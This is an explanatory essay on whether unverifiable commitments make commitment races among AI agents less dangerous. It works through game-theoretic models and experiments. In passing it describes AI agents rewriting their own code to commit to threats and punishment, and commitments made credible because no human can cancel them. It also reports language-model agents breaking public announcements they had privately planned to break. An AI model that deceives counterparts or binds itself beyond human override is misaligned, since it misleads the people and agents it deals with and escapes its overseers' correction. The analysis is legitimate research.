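# Whether unverifiable commitments make commitment races among AI agents less dangerous

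## What a commitment race is and what makes a commitment work

A commitment race happens when agents, which can be people, companies, states or AI systems, each gain by binding themselves to a demand before learning what the others have bound themselves to. Whoever binds first leaves the others to choose between giving way and a breakdown that hurts everyone, so each has a reason to hurry. If two agents bind themselves to incompatible demands at the same time, neither can back down, and both lose what they were bargaining over. People who think about advanced AI have discussed such races since at least 2009, partly because a program may be able to bind itself far more firmly than a person can. The idea that binding oneself can be an advantage is older and comes from economics.

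A commitment here is a restriction an agent puts on its own future choices so that it will act as announced even if it later prefers not to. Without such a restriction, even a sincerely stated intention is not a commitment.

### Winning by giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) started with two parties who both know the range of deals that would leave each of them better off than no deal. Whatever deal they reach in that range, at least one of them would have accepted less rather than walk away, and the other knows it. So nothing in the situation itself determines which deal they reach. Each party concedes only if it expects the other not to.

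Schelling's answer was that one party can settle the matter by irreversibly giving up some of its own freedom. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Being free to retreat is a handicap because the other side can count on the retreat. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that the idea came to him in graduate school, and that he then saw it at work during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Game theorists had mostly avoided the problem by assumption. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) quotes the leading game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who credit Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

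His main example is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants the seller to believe that he will pay no more than $16,000. Saying so won't convince the seller, who knows he would pay more. But a true claim is usually easier to prove than a false one, so the buyer should make his claim true. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to choose between accepting $16,000 and keeping the house.

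The trick works only if the commitment is irreversible and the other side learns of it. Schelling explains how each condition can fail. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, warning that otherwise he will sell at $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. In that case the bet has only shifted the haggling to the third party. The bet holds if the third party is hard to reach, or has a reputation to protect for never renegotiating. A bet that the seller never hears about leaves the buyer worse off than no bet, because the seller holds out for $18,000 in good faith, the buyer cannot pay it, and there is no sale. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the builders of a doomsday machine make the same mistake by switching it on before they have told anyone.

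The bet changes what the buyer gains from each choice, while burning one's boats removes a choice altogether. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls the first a "soft" commitment device and the second a "hard" one. It also separates devices that one agent can use alone from those that need everybody's consent. A race needs devices that an agent can use alone, since nobody can be surprised by a device they had to agree to.

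Schelling also described something very close to a commitment race. In his example, everyone in a culture accepts the words "cross my heart" as binding. If a buyer and seller know each other's limits, whoever speaks first can set the price. One says "$16,000, cross my heart", and the other can only accept or refuse. But suppose they bargain by letter, and the oath takes effect on signature. While one letter is in the post, the other party may already have signed its own. Both are then bound to incompatible positions, and there is no sale.

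### An example with numbers

In a small game, two agents divide a surplus worth 10. One agent, the claimant, says it is bound to demand 8. The other, the responder, must concede or refuse.

| What happens | Claimant gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both are moderate | 5 | 5 |
| The claimant holds firm on 8 and the responder concedes | 8 | 2 |
| Both hold firm | 0 | 0 |
| The claimant demands 8 without being bound, and the responder refuses | 5 | 5 |

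If the claimant really is bound, refusing counts as holding firm, so the responder gets 2 by conceding and 0 by refusing, and it should concede. If the claimant is free to back down, the responder gets 2 by conceding and 5 by refusing, so it should refuse. The demand may be worded identically in both cases.

Agents have an incentive to race because the one that binds first, in full view, gets 8 instead of 5, while the other gets 3 less. But suppose that both agents must decide whether to bind before either can see what the other has done, as in the bargaining by letter. Binding is then the better choice if the other agent stays moderate, and the worse one if the other has bound itself. In an equilibrium, no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. There are therefore two equilibria in which exactly one agent binds, but nothing determines which agent that should be.

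There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent binds with probability 0.6. Binding then yields 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 on average, and staying moderate yields 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.2, so neither agent can do better by changing its strategy. They collide 36% of the time, meaning that neither gives way and the surplus is lost. Fear of a collision holds the agents back somewhat, as Schelling expected, but not enough, since each still expects only 3.2 when both would get 5 by staying moderate.

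### Why AI agents might race

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo popularized the term "commitment race" in a 2019 forum post, *The Commitment Races problem*. The post is about agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. Such an agent does not care how its options arose, even if they are bad because somebody has been threatening it. Kokotajlo calls these agents bullies and cowards because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and will themselves give in to a credible threat unless their reputation in later dealings matters more to them.

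When two of these agents interact, each knows that the other will adapt to any commitment it finds already in place, so each has an incentive to commit first. In the example game, an agent that responds only to consequences will accept 2 once it knows that the claimant is bound to 8. A claimant that knows this has an incentive to bind itself to 8.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to refer to the order of events on each agent's own timeline, not to clock time. Each agent learns about the others and makes choices along that timeline, and it commits first if it binds itself before it learns of the other's commitment. An agent that binds itself on Friday, without knowing that a rival did so on Monday, is not yielding to the rival.

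Agents that are good at prediction can learn what others will demand just by thinking, before they meet them, and once they know about a demand, they tend to give in to it. So each agent has a motive to commit before it has thought for long. It may even permanently adopt whatever policy looks best on its present beliefs, which amounts to making many commitments at once. Each agent gains by committing early, even though all of them would do better if everyone learned more first.

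The danger is that the agents commit in ignorance of each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One system counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. When they meet years later, they are locked into a war.

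The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions often agree, but cases where they differ are easy to find. Suppose two agents divide 10 units and one of them has no use for more than 6. The Nash solution gives them 5 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides the units in proportion to the most each agent could have got, 10 and 6, so they receive 6.25 and 3.75. If the agent that can use all 10 follows Kalai-Smorodinsky, it will ask for 6.25 and consider that fair. If the other agent has bound itself to punish any demand above the Nash share, it will treat the request as an attack, even though neither agent set out to exploit the other.

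*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives a plainer version. CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems. In the example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can verify what the other has done until after a delay. The delay plays the same role as Schelling's postal service, because both AIs may lock in the demand before they find out what the other has done.

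Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to be dangerous may not foresee this problem in time, because the incentive pushes them to commit while they are still relatively ignorant. That seems right, but it doesn't establish how strong the pressure is, since the same agents also have reasons to wait and learn. Kokotajlo grants this. He presented the post as strong claims weakly held and denied that disastrous commitments are the default outcome, though a year later he added that he thought the problem was among the most important to think about.

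Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, so we shouldn't expect worse from AI. One reply is that they do happen among people, especially under anarchy. Kokotajlo also suggests that some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against and may care less about their reputation. The two reasons most relevant to commitment concern binding and credibility.

The claim about binding is that an AI system can "just alter the code". A person cannot bind themselves for life at will. Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves, and that most of the ways they try are ambiguous or uncertain. If self-modification gives software such a way, AI agents are closer to the "cross my heart" culture than any human society has been.

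The argument about credibility is weaker. Kokotajlo says that credibility will be much easier for AI, "especially in an acausal context", which means bargaining between agents that never communicate and affect each other only by predicting each other's reasoning. He concludes that bluffing is impossible there because others are in effect watching an agent's thoughts. That may be right, but two AI agents that exchange messages over a network are not in that setting. An agent that can rewrite its own code may still be unable to show another agent that it has done so, although cryptographic proofs of which program ran may close part of the gap.

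Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that no human can cancel them. This gives people who want to be believed a reason to hand the decision to a machine. They cite the precedent of Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", the automated system the Soviet Union built to guarantee a nuclear launch even if its leadership was out of action.

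### Being bound, being seen to be bound, and faking it

Three questions about a claimant are easy to confuse: whether it has bound itself, whether the responder can see this if it has, and whether its claim would look any different if it had not.

Hammond and colleagues draw part of this distinction when they separate a commitment, which is a fact about the agent, from a credible commitment, which is one that others believe. A genuine commitment, one that restricts the agent, can go unseen or unbelieved. The responder then refuses the demand for 8, expecting 5, and both get 0. (A responder can also refuse to look at any claims, which is itself a commitment.) A feigned commitment, where the claimant says it is bound but can still back down, wins 8 if believed, just as a genuine one would.

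Verifiability is how well the responder can tell genuine commitments from feigned ones. Suppose the responder can run a check that a genuine commitment passes with probability *t* and a feigned one passes with probability *f*. Verifiability is full when *t* is 1 and *f* is 0, and there is none when *t* and *f* are equal, however high *t* is. For example, if the check consists of reading a message that says "I have deleted my ability to accept less than 8", an agent that has deleted nothing can send the same message, so *f* is as high as *t* and the responder learns nothing from a pass.

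People often find it hard to fake commitment. Schelling remarks that a man who knocks at the door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot, and a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to look as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. Software lacks these physical signs. Hammond and colleagues note that a developer can claim to be running one agent while running another, and a language model can announce anything.

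There is now fairly good evidence that an announcement on its own is worth little. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play six standard games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where rewards depend on the lowest effort in the group, but did so 61.9% of the time in a game where one agent has to volunteer to give up part of its payoff. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the private plan. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models also break promises for their own gain in one-shot games, though the experimenters had assigned those promises.

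None of these agents could bind itself, so the experiments cannot show whether a responder could recognize a genuine commitment. Even so, when Shi and colleagues mixed models from different developers, some models treated the other models' announcements as binding, while others treated them as mere talk. The resulting gaps in payoff appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten.

The question is whether commitment races among AI agents become less dangerous when the agents cannot tell a genuine commitment from a feigned one.

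## The argument that cheap faking ends the race

Schelling's house buyer gains nothing from his bet if the seller never hears of it. A commenter under *The Commitment Races problem* raised the same point against the idea of a race. The commenter wrote that a commitment is useless unless the agent can credibly communicate it, so an agent has no reason to rewrite how it makes decisions unless it expects others to observe the change. Massey (2014), in *Essays on the use of commitment and tough negotiation tactics in bargaining*, argues that if the other side cannot tell a bluff from a real commitment, it will treat the two alike. One may therefore as well bluff and avoid the "needless sacrifice of freedom" that committing would involve.

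Together, the two remarks form an argument that commitment races among AI agents will end on their own if software can fake self-binding easily and convincingly.

### The argument in the example game

When the responder in the example game refuses the demand for 8, both sides get 0 if the claimant is bound and 5 each if it is not. Suppose that announcing a commitment does not itself reduce the claimant's payoff, and that the responder cannot tell a real commitment from a fake one. Let *g* be the share of claimants that are bound.

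1. Every agent claims to be bound. An unbound agent that makes the claim gets 8 if the responder concedes and 5 if the responder refuses. It would have got 5 by staying moderate, so it has nothing to lose.
2. Because bound and unbound agents all make the same claim, hearing the claim tells the responder nothing. The responder can go only by *g*.
3. Conceding gives the responder 2. Refusing gives it 5 with probability 1 − *g* and 0 with probability *g*, which is 5(1 − *g*) on average. It should therefore refuse when 5(1 − *g*) is more than 2, that is, when *g* is below 0.6.
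4. Suppose *g* is below 0.6. Responders refuse, so bound claimants get 0 while unbound ones get 5. No agent that foresees this will bind itself, and *g* falls to zero.
5. Suppose *g* is above 0.6. Responders concede to everyone, and fakers earn the same 8 as agents that are really bound. But binding has a cost, if only in lost flexibility, and fakers don't pay it. Agents therefore turn to faking until *g* drops below 0.6, at which point responders stop believing anyone and step 4 applies.
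6. In the end nobody binds, responders ignore all claims, and each side gets 5.

If this is right, no agent has a reason to hurry. Being the first to do something that nobody can see brings no advantage.

Steps 4 and 5 follow from comparing the expected payoffs of a bound claimant and a faker. Let *r* be the probability that the responder refuses and *c* the payoff a claimant loses by binding itself. A bound claimant expects 8(1 − *r*) − *c*, and a faker expects 8(1 − *r*) + 5*r*. The faker's payoff is higher by 5*r* + *c*, which is positive whatever the responder does, so a claimant can see that faking is better without predicting whether responders will believe it.

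This may seem to contradict the case of bargaining by letter, in which agents do bind themselves unseen. But there the letter eventually arrives and the recipient believes it. A recipient that has stayed moderate then gives way, and that is the only reason binding ever pays. If recipients never believe such letters, a moderate agent refuses, and the agent that bound itself gets 0. The average payoff in the letter game is 3.2 each, so on these numbers both sides are much better off when neither can prove anything. (The example simply assumes that two unbound agents split the surplus evenly. Real agents would still have to settle on a split somehow.)

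The threshold of 0.6 depends on the size of the demand. For a demand of *d*, between 5 and 10, the responder gets 10 − *d* by conceding, so it refuses when *g* is below (*d* − 5)/5. A demand for 9 succeeds only if more than 80% of claimants are bound, while a demand for 6 succeeds if more than 20% are. Faking therefore has to be more common to stop small demands above an even split than to stop large ones.

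The threshold also depends on how bad a collision is. If a collision leaves each side with −*L* instead of 0, a responder facing a demand for 8 refuses only when *g* is below 3/(5 + *L*). This threshold is 0.2 when *L* is 10 and 0.05 when *L* is 55, so a responder that fears something like a war will give in even if more than nine claims in ten are false. A higher *L* also makes binding worse for the claimant, so agents still prefer to fake, but fakers can gain from the fear of a collision for much longer.

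Step 5 also makes the decline of *g* sound easier than it would be. An agent that is already bound cannot switch to faking, because a real commitment cannot be dropped, so the share falls only as new agents arrive and fake. Suppose that 80 out of 100 claimants are bound and that every newcomer fakes. After 34 newcomers the share is 80/134, just under 0.6, and responders begin to refuse everybody. From then on, the 80 bound agents collide with every responder they meet. The argument explains why agents would stop binding themselves, but not how those already bound would avoid these collisions. A population that starts with only talk, like the language models that Shi and colleagues tested, avoids this stage.

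### Contracts that nobody else can see

Economists have studied a similar problem in firms and people that act through others. An owner who wants to bargain hard can hire a manager and pay them to be tough. If the contract is public and binding, it works much like the house buyer's bet. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can still work as a commitment when outsiders cannot observe it.

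Katz's answer was no, under two conditions. The owner and the manager must have the same preferences over income and effort, and everyone must know that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of getting a manager to do what the owner wants. As Koçkesen and Ok (2002) state the result in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, the game then has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with or without delegation. (The equilibria discussed so far are Nash equilibria.) If the game has just one such equilibrium, secret contracts don't change the outcome.

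A rival cannot react to a contract it cannot see. It acts on the contract it expects, whatever the owner actually signs. The best the owner can do is have the manager respond as well as possible to what the rival will do anyway, and the owner could have done that without a manager. An AI agent that secretly rewrites itself is in the owner's position, with its later self as the manager.

This is good support for the argument, though weaker than it may sound. If a game already has an equilibrium in which one side takes most of the surplus, secrecy does not remove it. Koçkesen and Ok point out two further gaps. The first is that Katz's model leaves out cases where outsiders know they are dealing with a delegate but have not seen the contract, which happens often. The second is that some Nash equilibria rest on threats a player would not carry out. One would ordinarily dismiss such equilibria,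 but a secret contract might give someone a reason to carry out the threat.

### What the argument takes for granted

The argument needs four premises:

- Binding costs the agent something.
- No agents are bound for other reasons.
- The responder judges *g* correctly.
- Faking is free, and nobody can detect it.

Suppose binding costs nothing. If all responders concede, then *r* and *c* are both zero, and a bound claimant does exactly as well as a faker. Agents have no reason to start faking, so a population in which *g* is above 0.6 can stay there. Massey likewise finds two equilibria in a bargaining model, one in which the claimant commits and the responder concedes, and another in which the claimant bluffs and the responder ignores the claim.

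Koçkesen and Ok's main example is a case of this kind. Player 1 makes player 2 either a low offer, which would give player 1 $5 and player 2 $1, or a high offer, which would give player 1 $1 and player 2 $5. If player 2 rejects the offer, both get nothing. When player 2 bargains in person, player 1 makes the low offer, knowing that player 2 will prefer $1 to nothing. But player 2 can hire a delegate on one of two contracts. A tough contract pays the delegate for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one, and a weak contract pays the delegate for accepting either. Player 1 can see that player 2 has hired a delegate but can't see which contract the delegate is on.

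In some equilibria, player 2 hires nobody and takes the $1. In others, player 2 hires a delegate, chooses the tough contract at least 80% of the time, and receives the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok consider hiring the more reasonable outcome, as long as the delegate costs less than the $4 that player 2 stands to gain and nobody can renegotiate the contract later. They reason that if a delegate with a weak contract gets a low offer, player 2 ends up worse off than bargaining in person, because player 2 has to pay the delegate. Player 1 should therefore conclude from seeing a delegate that the contract is probably tough, an inference game theorists call forward induction. Koçkesen and Ok prove a similar result for a wide class of two-person games in which the players move in turn, though only under restrictions on what the outside party may believe.

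Hiring somebody is a visible expense, unlike a bare announcement, so the example is not a direct counterexample to the argument about free claims. The secret commitment also survives only because being tough costs no more than pretending to be. The weak contract leaves player 2 with exactly as much as the tough one after a high offer, and with $1 more after a low offer. If the tough contract cost even a cent extra, player 2 would always choose the weak one. Player 1 would foresee this and make the low offer, and player 2 would have no reason to hire anybody. Massey's remark that one may as well bluff applies here too.

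Even occasional refusals can upset such a balance. In the game with the demand for 8, suppose that binding does not itself lower the claimant's payoff, but responders refuse 2% of the time, perhaps by mistake. A bound claimant then earns 7.84 on average and a faker earns 7.94. Since responders are unlikely to be perfectly reliable, the premise that binding lowers the payoff seems fairly safe for agents whose only reason to bind is to extract concessions.

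Some agents will bind themselves for other reasons. Katz thought that the conditions behind the negative result typically fail, and that terms an owner writes purely to handle incentives and risk can credibly commit the manager as a side effect. For example, a company might give its purchasing agent a fixed price ceiling so that no seller can talk the agent into overpaying. The company benefits from the ceiling even if sellers never learn of it, so a seller who understands why companies set ceilings has some reason to believe the agent when it says it cannot go higher. If such agents make up more than 60% of those demanding 8, responders should concede, and fakers will get 8 too. If they make up 10%, responders should refuse, and one meeting in ten ends in a collision even though nobody is racing.

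The premise about the responder's judgement matters more when the responder is too suspicious than when it is too trusting. A responder that thinks most claims are genuine when only 30% are will concede and get 2, though it could expect 3.5 by refusing. Nothing is lost overall, because the claimant gets the other 8 and the total is still 10. The mistake also gives no one a reason to bind, since a faker gains just as much from it. A responder that wrongly thinks most claims are false does more harm, because if 80% of claimants are bound and it refuses them all, it collides with that 80%.

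It is also unclear how responders would learn the true share. A responder that concedes never finds out whether the claimant would have backed down. If all responders concede, *g* could fall from 0.8 to 0.3 without any of them noticing, and fakers would keep collecting 8. The loss of belief in step 5 therefore requires some responders to refuse occasionally and learn from the result.

Evidence on how people interpret hidden arrangements gives cause for concern. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) reports an ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split and a responder accepts or rejects it. When responders used delegates and proposers could not observe the terms, responders got a smaller share, because proposers expected the delegates to be more willing to accept tough offers. Forward induction would have led them to expect the opposite. Proposers who used delegates got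 a larger share, although their delegates did not serve as a commitment device. AI agents may draw different inferences than these human players did, but what a responder should conclude from a hidden commitment may be a poor guide to what it will conclude.

Claimants can misjudge what others can see, too. An agent that wrongly believes others can inspect its code may bind itself, expecting them to verify the commitment. They hear only an unsupported claim and refuse, so both sides get 0. Faking is the better choice only for an agent that knows its commitment will look like everyone else's. An agent in the hurry Kokotajlo feared may not consider what others can see, but the reasoning is short, so it is not much to expect of a capable agent.

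The remaining premise is that faking is free and undetectable, though the argument doesn't strictly need faking to be free. If faking lowers an agent's payoff by *k*, including any penalty or loss of reputation, the faker's advantage over a bound claimant becomes 5*r* + *c* − *k*. When responders concede, the argument requires only that faking lower the payoff less than binding does. Suppose instead that a convincing fake lowers it by 1 and binding lowers it by 0.2. As long as responders concede, a bound claimant earns 7.8 and a faker only 7, so agents will bind themselves and responders will be right to believe them. Agents then have an incentive to commit first again, even though no responder can tell a fake from a real commitment.

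People do make false claims when those claims really carry no penalty. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an ultimatum experiment in which the proposer could let a third party decide how to divide the money. The proposer could also send the responder a message about whether they had delegated the decision, which the responder could not verify. Many proposers made the decision themselves but claimed to have delegated it. They lied about who had decided, not about being unable to back down, but their incentive was similar to the one in step 1.

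For AI agents, the argument's most doubtful premise is that nobody can detect a fake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo “equilibrium”* assumes the opposite in its model of AI bargaining, where agents credibly report to each other what they demand and what they would do if bargaining failed. In reply to the commenter, Kokotajlo set aside agents that bargain purely by predicting each other, where bluffing is supposed to be impossible. For agents that deal with each other in the ordinary way, Kokotajlo granted that the situation is messy but still thought races might happen.

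Even in the economic results, a commitment can benefit a player when others have only some chance of seeing it. Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe situations in which a player benefits from delegating even though the delegation is unobservable and the player could have played in person. The benefit depends partly on whether the player gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely others are to observe the delegation.

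A responder that sees an offer imperfectly will not necessarily do better than one that sees nothing and worse than one that sees everything. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* analyses an ultimatum game with such a responder. The responder must reject some offers, even if both sides know each other's preferences, and the less accurately it sees the offer, the greater the risk that bargaining breaks down.

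## When commitments are seen with a little noise

The other side may learn of a commitment through a channel that is sometimes wrong. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that even slight noise in how the second mover observes the first mover's choice, such as a channel that is right 99% of the time, eliminates the advantage of moving first.

If this held for AI agents, there would be less reason to worry about commitment races. Any check on another agent's code is likely to be imperfect, so no agent would gain by committing first, even if none could fake a commitment.

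### Why a follower that is sure ignores the signal

Bagwell's game has a leader, which moves first and cannot take its move back, and a follower, which moves second. They correspond to the claimant and the responder. The leader can commit to an aggressive course or stay moderate, and the follower can give way or hold out. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, lists the payoffs in Bagwell's example, here with the leader's first:

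| | Follower gives way | Follower holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Leader commits | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader stays moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 less by committing, whatever the follower does, but the leader earns 2 more when the follower gives way than when the follower holds out. Committing therefore benefits the leader only if it raises the follower's chance of giving way by more than 50 percentage points. The follower does best to give way to a committed leader and to hold out against a moderate one.

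If both players move at the same time, the leader's choice cannot influence the follower's, so the leader stays moderate, the follower holds out, and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move perfectly, the leader commits and gets 5, and the follower gets 2.

Now suppose the follower sees only a signal, which reads "committed" or "moderate" and is wrong 1% of the time, whichever is true. (In the notation for checks, *t* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.01.) We start with pure strategies, in which no agent randomizes.

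1. Suppose the follower is sure that the leader commits. If the signal reads "moderate", the follower concludes that this must be one of the 1% of errors, and gives way regardless.
2. A leader that expects the follower to give way regardless earns 6 by staying moderate and 5 by committing. It stays moderate, so the follower was wrong to be sure.
3. Suppose instead the follower is sure that the leader stays moderate. It treats a "committed" signal as an error and holds out. The leader then gets 4 by staying moderate and 3 by committing, so it does stay moderate, and the follower was right.

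The only pure equilibrium is the one in which nobody commits. The argument for this doesn't depend on the size of the error rate, so it holds even for one error in a million. Without errors, it fails at the first step, because a follower that sees a moderate leader cannot attribute this to a faulty signal.

The follower in Bagwell's model sees a very accurate signal of the leader's move, but it still acts on what it expected the leader to do, like the rival in Katz's result on secret contracts.

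### A mixed equilibrium that keeps most of the advantage

The weak point in Bagwell's argument is its restriction to pure strategies. In reply, van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium, one with some randomizing, that is close to the perfect-observation outcome when the noise is small.

In this equilibrium the leader commits with probability 1 − *e*, where *e* is the error rate. The follower always gives way after a "committed" signal, and gives way after a "moderate" signal with probability (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).

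The follower is willing to randomize because a "moderate" signal has two equally likely explanations. Either the leader committed and the signal is wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*) × *e*, or the leader stayed moderate and the signal is right, which has probability *e* × (1 − *e*). Giving way and holding out therefore both yield the follower 2.5 on average.

The leader is willing to randomize if committing adds exactly 1/2 to the probability that the follower gives way. Committing adds 1 − 2*e* to the probability of a "committed" signal. If *q* is the probability that the follower gives way after the opposite signal, the condition is (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *q*) = 1/2, and solving for *q* gives the formula above.

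At 1% noise, *q* is 0.49 and the leader earns 4.99 on average. At 10% noise, *q* is 0.375 and the leader earns 4.875. The leader would earn 5 with perfect observation and 4 without commitment, so it keeps about 99% of the advantage at 1% noise and 87.5% at 10%. Noise also causes accidental clashes, in which a committed leader meets a follower that holds out and both get their worst payoff. These happen 0.5% of the time at 1% noise and 5.6% at 10%.

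Turocy's calculations show that an equilibrium with frequent commitment exists only if the signal is right at least 75% of the time. (A signal that is wrong at least that often would do equally well, since the follower could read it backwards.) A concession is worth twice what the leader sacrifices by committing, so committing has to raise the probability of a concession by at least 0.5. If the signal is wrong with probability *e*, committing raises that probability by only 1 − 2*e*, even if the follower always obeys the signal. If a concession were worth ten times the sacrifice, an accuracy of 55% would be enough for the leader.

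In a third equilibrium, the leader commits with probability *e* and earns about 4.01 at 1% noise. In equilibrium, then, the leader may commit almost always, almost never, or never. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a method for choosing among equilibria that selects the one with almost constant commitment. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found that, even with several leaders and followers, at least one outcome of the noise-free game remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when a little noise is added, provided the payoffs contain no special coincidences such as ties.

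One can also interpret the probabilities as shares of a population of leaders. This avoids assuming that a leader randomizes in exactly the right proportion, which may seem odd when it has nothing to gain by doing so. At 10% noise, nine leaders in ten commit, and the signal is worth reading because one in ten does not.

### Doubt, and the cost of looking

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace Bagwell's result to the follower's certainty. A follower that already knows what the leader has done learns nothing by looking, so the leader cannot influence it. They argue that real followers always have some doubt about the leader's rationality, preferences or beliefs. Maggi (1999), in *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, had earlier studied leaders with private information, which can restore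 the value of commitment.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer say that the slightest uncertainty makes information valuable. That claim is too strong for a noisy signal, because the doubt has to be large enough for the signal to change the follower's mind. Suppose that 2% of leaders stay moderate for reasons of their own, and that the signal is wrong 1% of the time. A "moderate" signal is then about twice as likely to be right as wrong, so the follower should hold out. It should therefore act on the signal whether it reads "committed" or "moderate", which gives all the other leaders a clear reason to commit. If only 0.5% of leaders stay moderate, a "moderate" signal is probably an error and Bagwell's reasoning applies again. In this game, moderate leaders must be more common than errors for the signal to affect the follower's choice. Binding is unlikely to be universal among AI agents, so a fairly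 accurate check would probably meet that condition.

The kind of imperfection in what the follower sees also matters. In Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer's own example, the follower either sees the leader's move perfectly, with probability *p*, or sees nothing. Without commitment, each side gets 6. If the leader commits and the follower gives way, the leader gets 7 and the follower gets 2. When *p* is at least 3/4, there is a pure equilibrium in which the leader commits and the follower gives way even if it has seen nothing. A leader that stayed moderate instead would get 6 if the follower saw this and 10 if the follower gave way without seeing it. That averages 10 − 4*p*, which is at most the 7 it gets by committing. When *p* is below 2/3, the leader does not commit.

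A check that occasionally fails to run undermines commitment less than Bagwell's argument suggests, because the check is never wrong when it does run. If a check always runs but is occasionally wrong, the follower can dismiss any particular result as an error.

Observing a commitment may also use up resources, such as the computing time needed to inspect another agent's code. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) analyse two rivals who spend effort to win a prize, like lobbies competing over a law. The second to move can pay to see how much effort the first has made. Because the second can predict that effort, it never pays, however low the price, and the first mover loses its advantage.

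Randomizing does not help here, because the leader has a single best level of effort and would always choose it. Morgan and Várdy report that in games with only a few options, randomizing does restore the advantage if the fee for looking is low enough. The advantage also survives if the second mover can pay to see the result of the effort, such as the length of a rival's long jump. The result depends partly on luck, so the second mover cannot deduce it in advance and has reason to pay a small fee to see it.

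*The Fragility of Commitment*, a later paper, extends the negative result to many standard games. It also reports that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for example if they usually but not always choose the better option. The case for expecting noise or small costs to end a race therefore depends on agents reasoning almost perfectly and expecting others to do the same.

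### What people do with a noisy signal

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics students. Each of three groups had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds, each against a new opponent. The leader got 4.80 German marks if they committed and the follower gave way, and 3.20 if neither happened. Committing cost the leader half of what a concession was worth, as in Bagwell's example, and the equilibrium probabilities are the same.

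In the two groups with noise, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The chip determined whether the signal that the experimenters wrote on the outside was right or wrong. Followers made their decision before opening the envelope. The number of leaders who committed, out of 20, was as follows:

| Error rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
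|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

Commitment rose in both of the lower two rows as the students gained experience, though it would have died out if Bagwell's pure equilibrium described how people play. The 10% noise did deter leaders at first, and only 7 committed, compared with 15 in the group without noise. Commitment declined in the group without noise for no obvious strategic reason, and Huck and Müller suspect boredom or a vague concern for fairness.

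They also ran a ten-round session at 10% noise with 22 other students. Only 3 of the 11 leaders committed in the first round. Nine did in each of the last three rounds, and the same two held back each time. Those two said afterwards that staying moderate seemed less risky.

The leaders' choices came close to the mixed equilibrium, but the followers seem to have done something simpler. Huck and Müller's explanation is that they mostly took the signal to be the leader's actual move. Across the noisy sessions, followers held out after only 16 of just over 200 "committed" signals. They gave way after 14 of 102 "moderate" signals (about 14%), by a count from Huck and Müller's tables, whereas the mixed equilibrium predicts 49% at the lower noise level and 37.5% at the higher one. Huck and Müller could not statistically rule out the equilibrium for experienced followers, but the final rounds they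 tested contained only five "moderate" signals.

A follower loses very little through this habit. Against a leader that always commits, a follower that obeys a signal with 10% noise loses 1.60 marks in one round out of ten, an average of 0.16 marks a round. A leader facing such followers earns an average of 4.48 marks by committing and 3.52 by staying moderate. The leaders therefore had a strong incentive to learn to commit, while the followers had almost no incentive to learn to ignore the signal.

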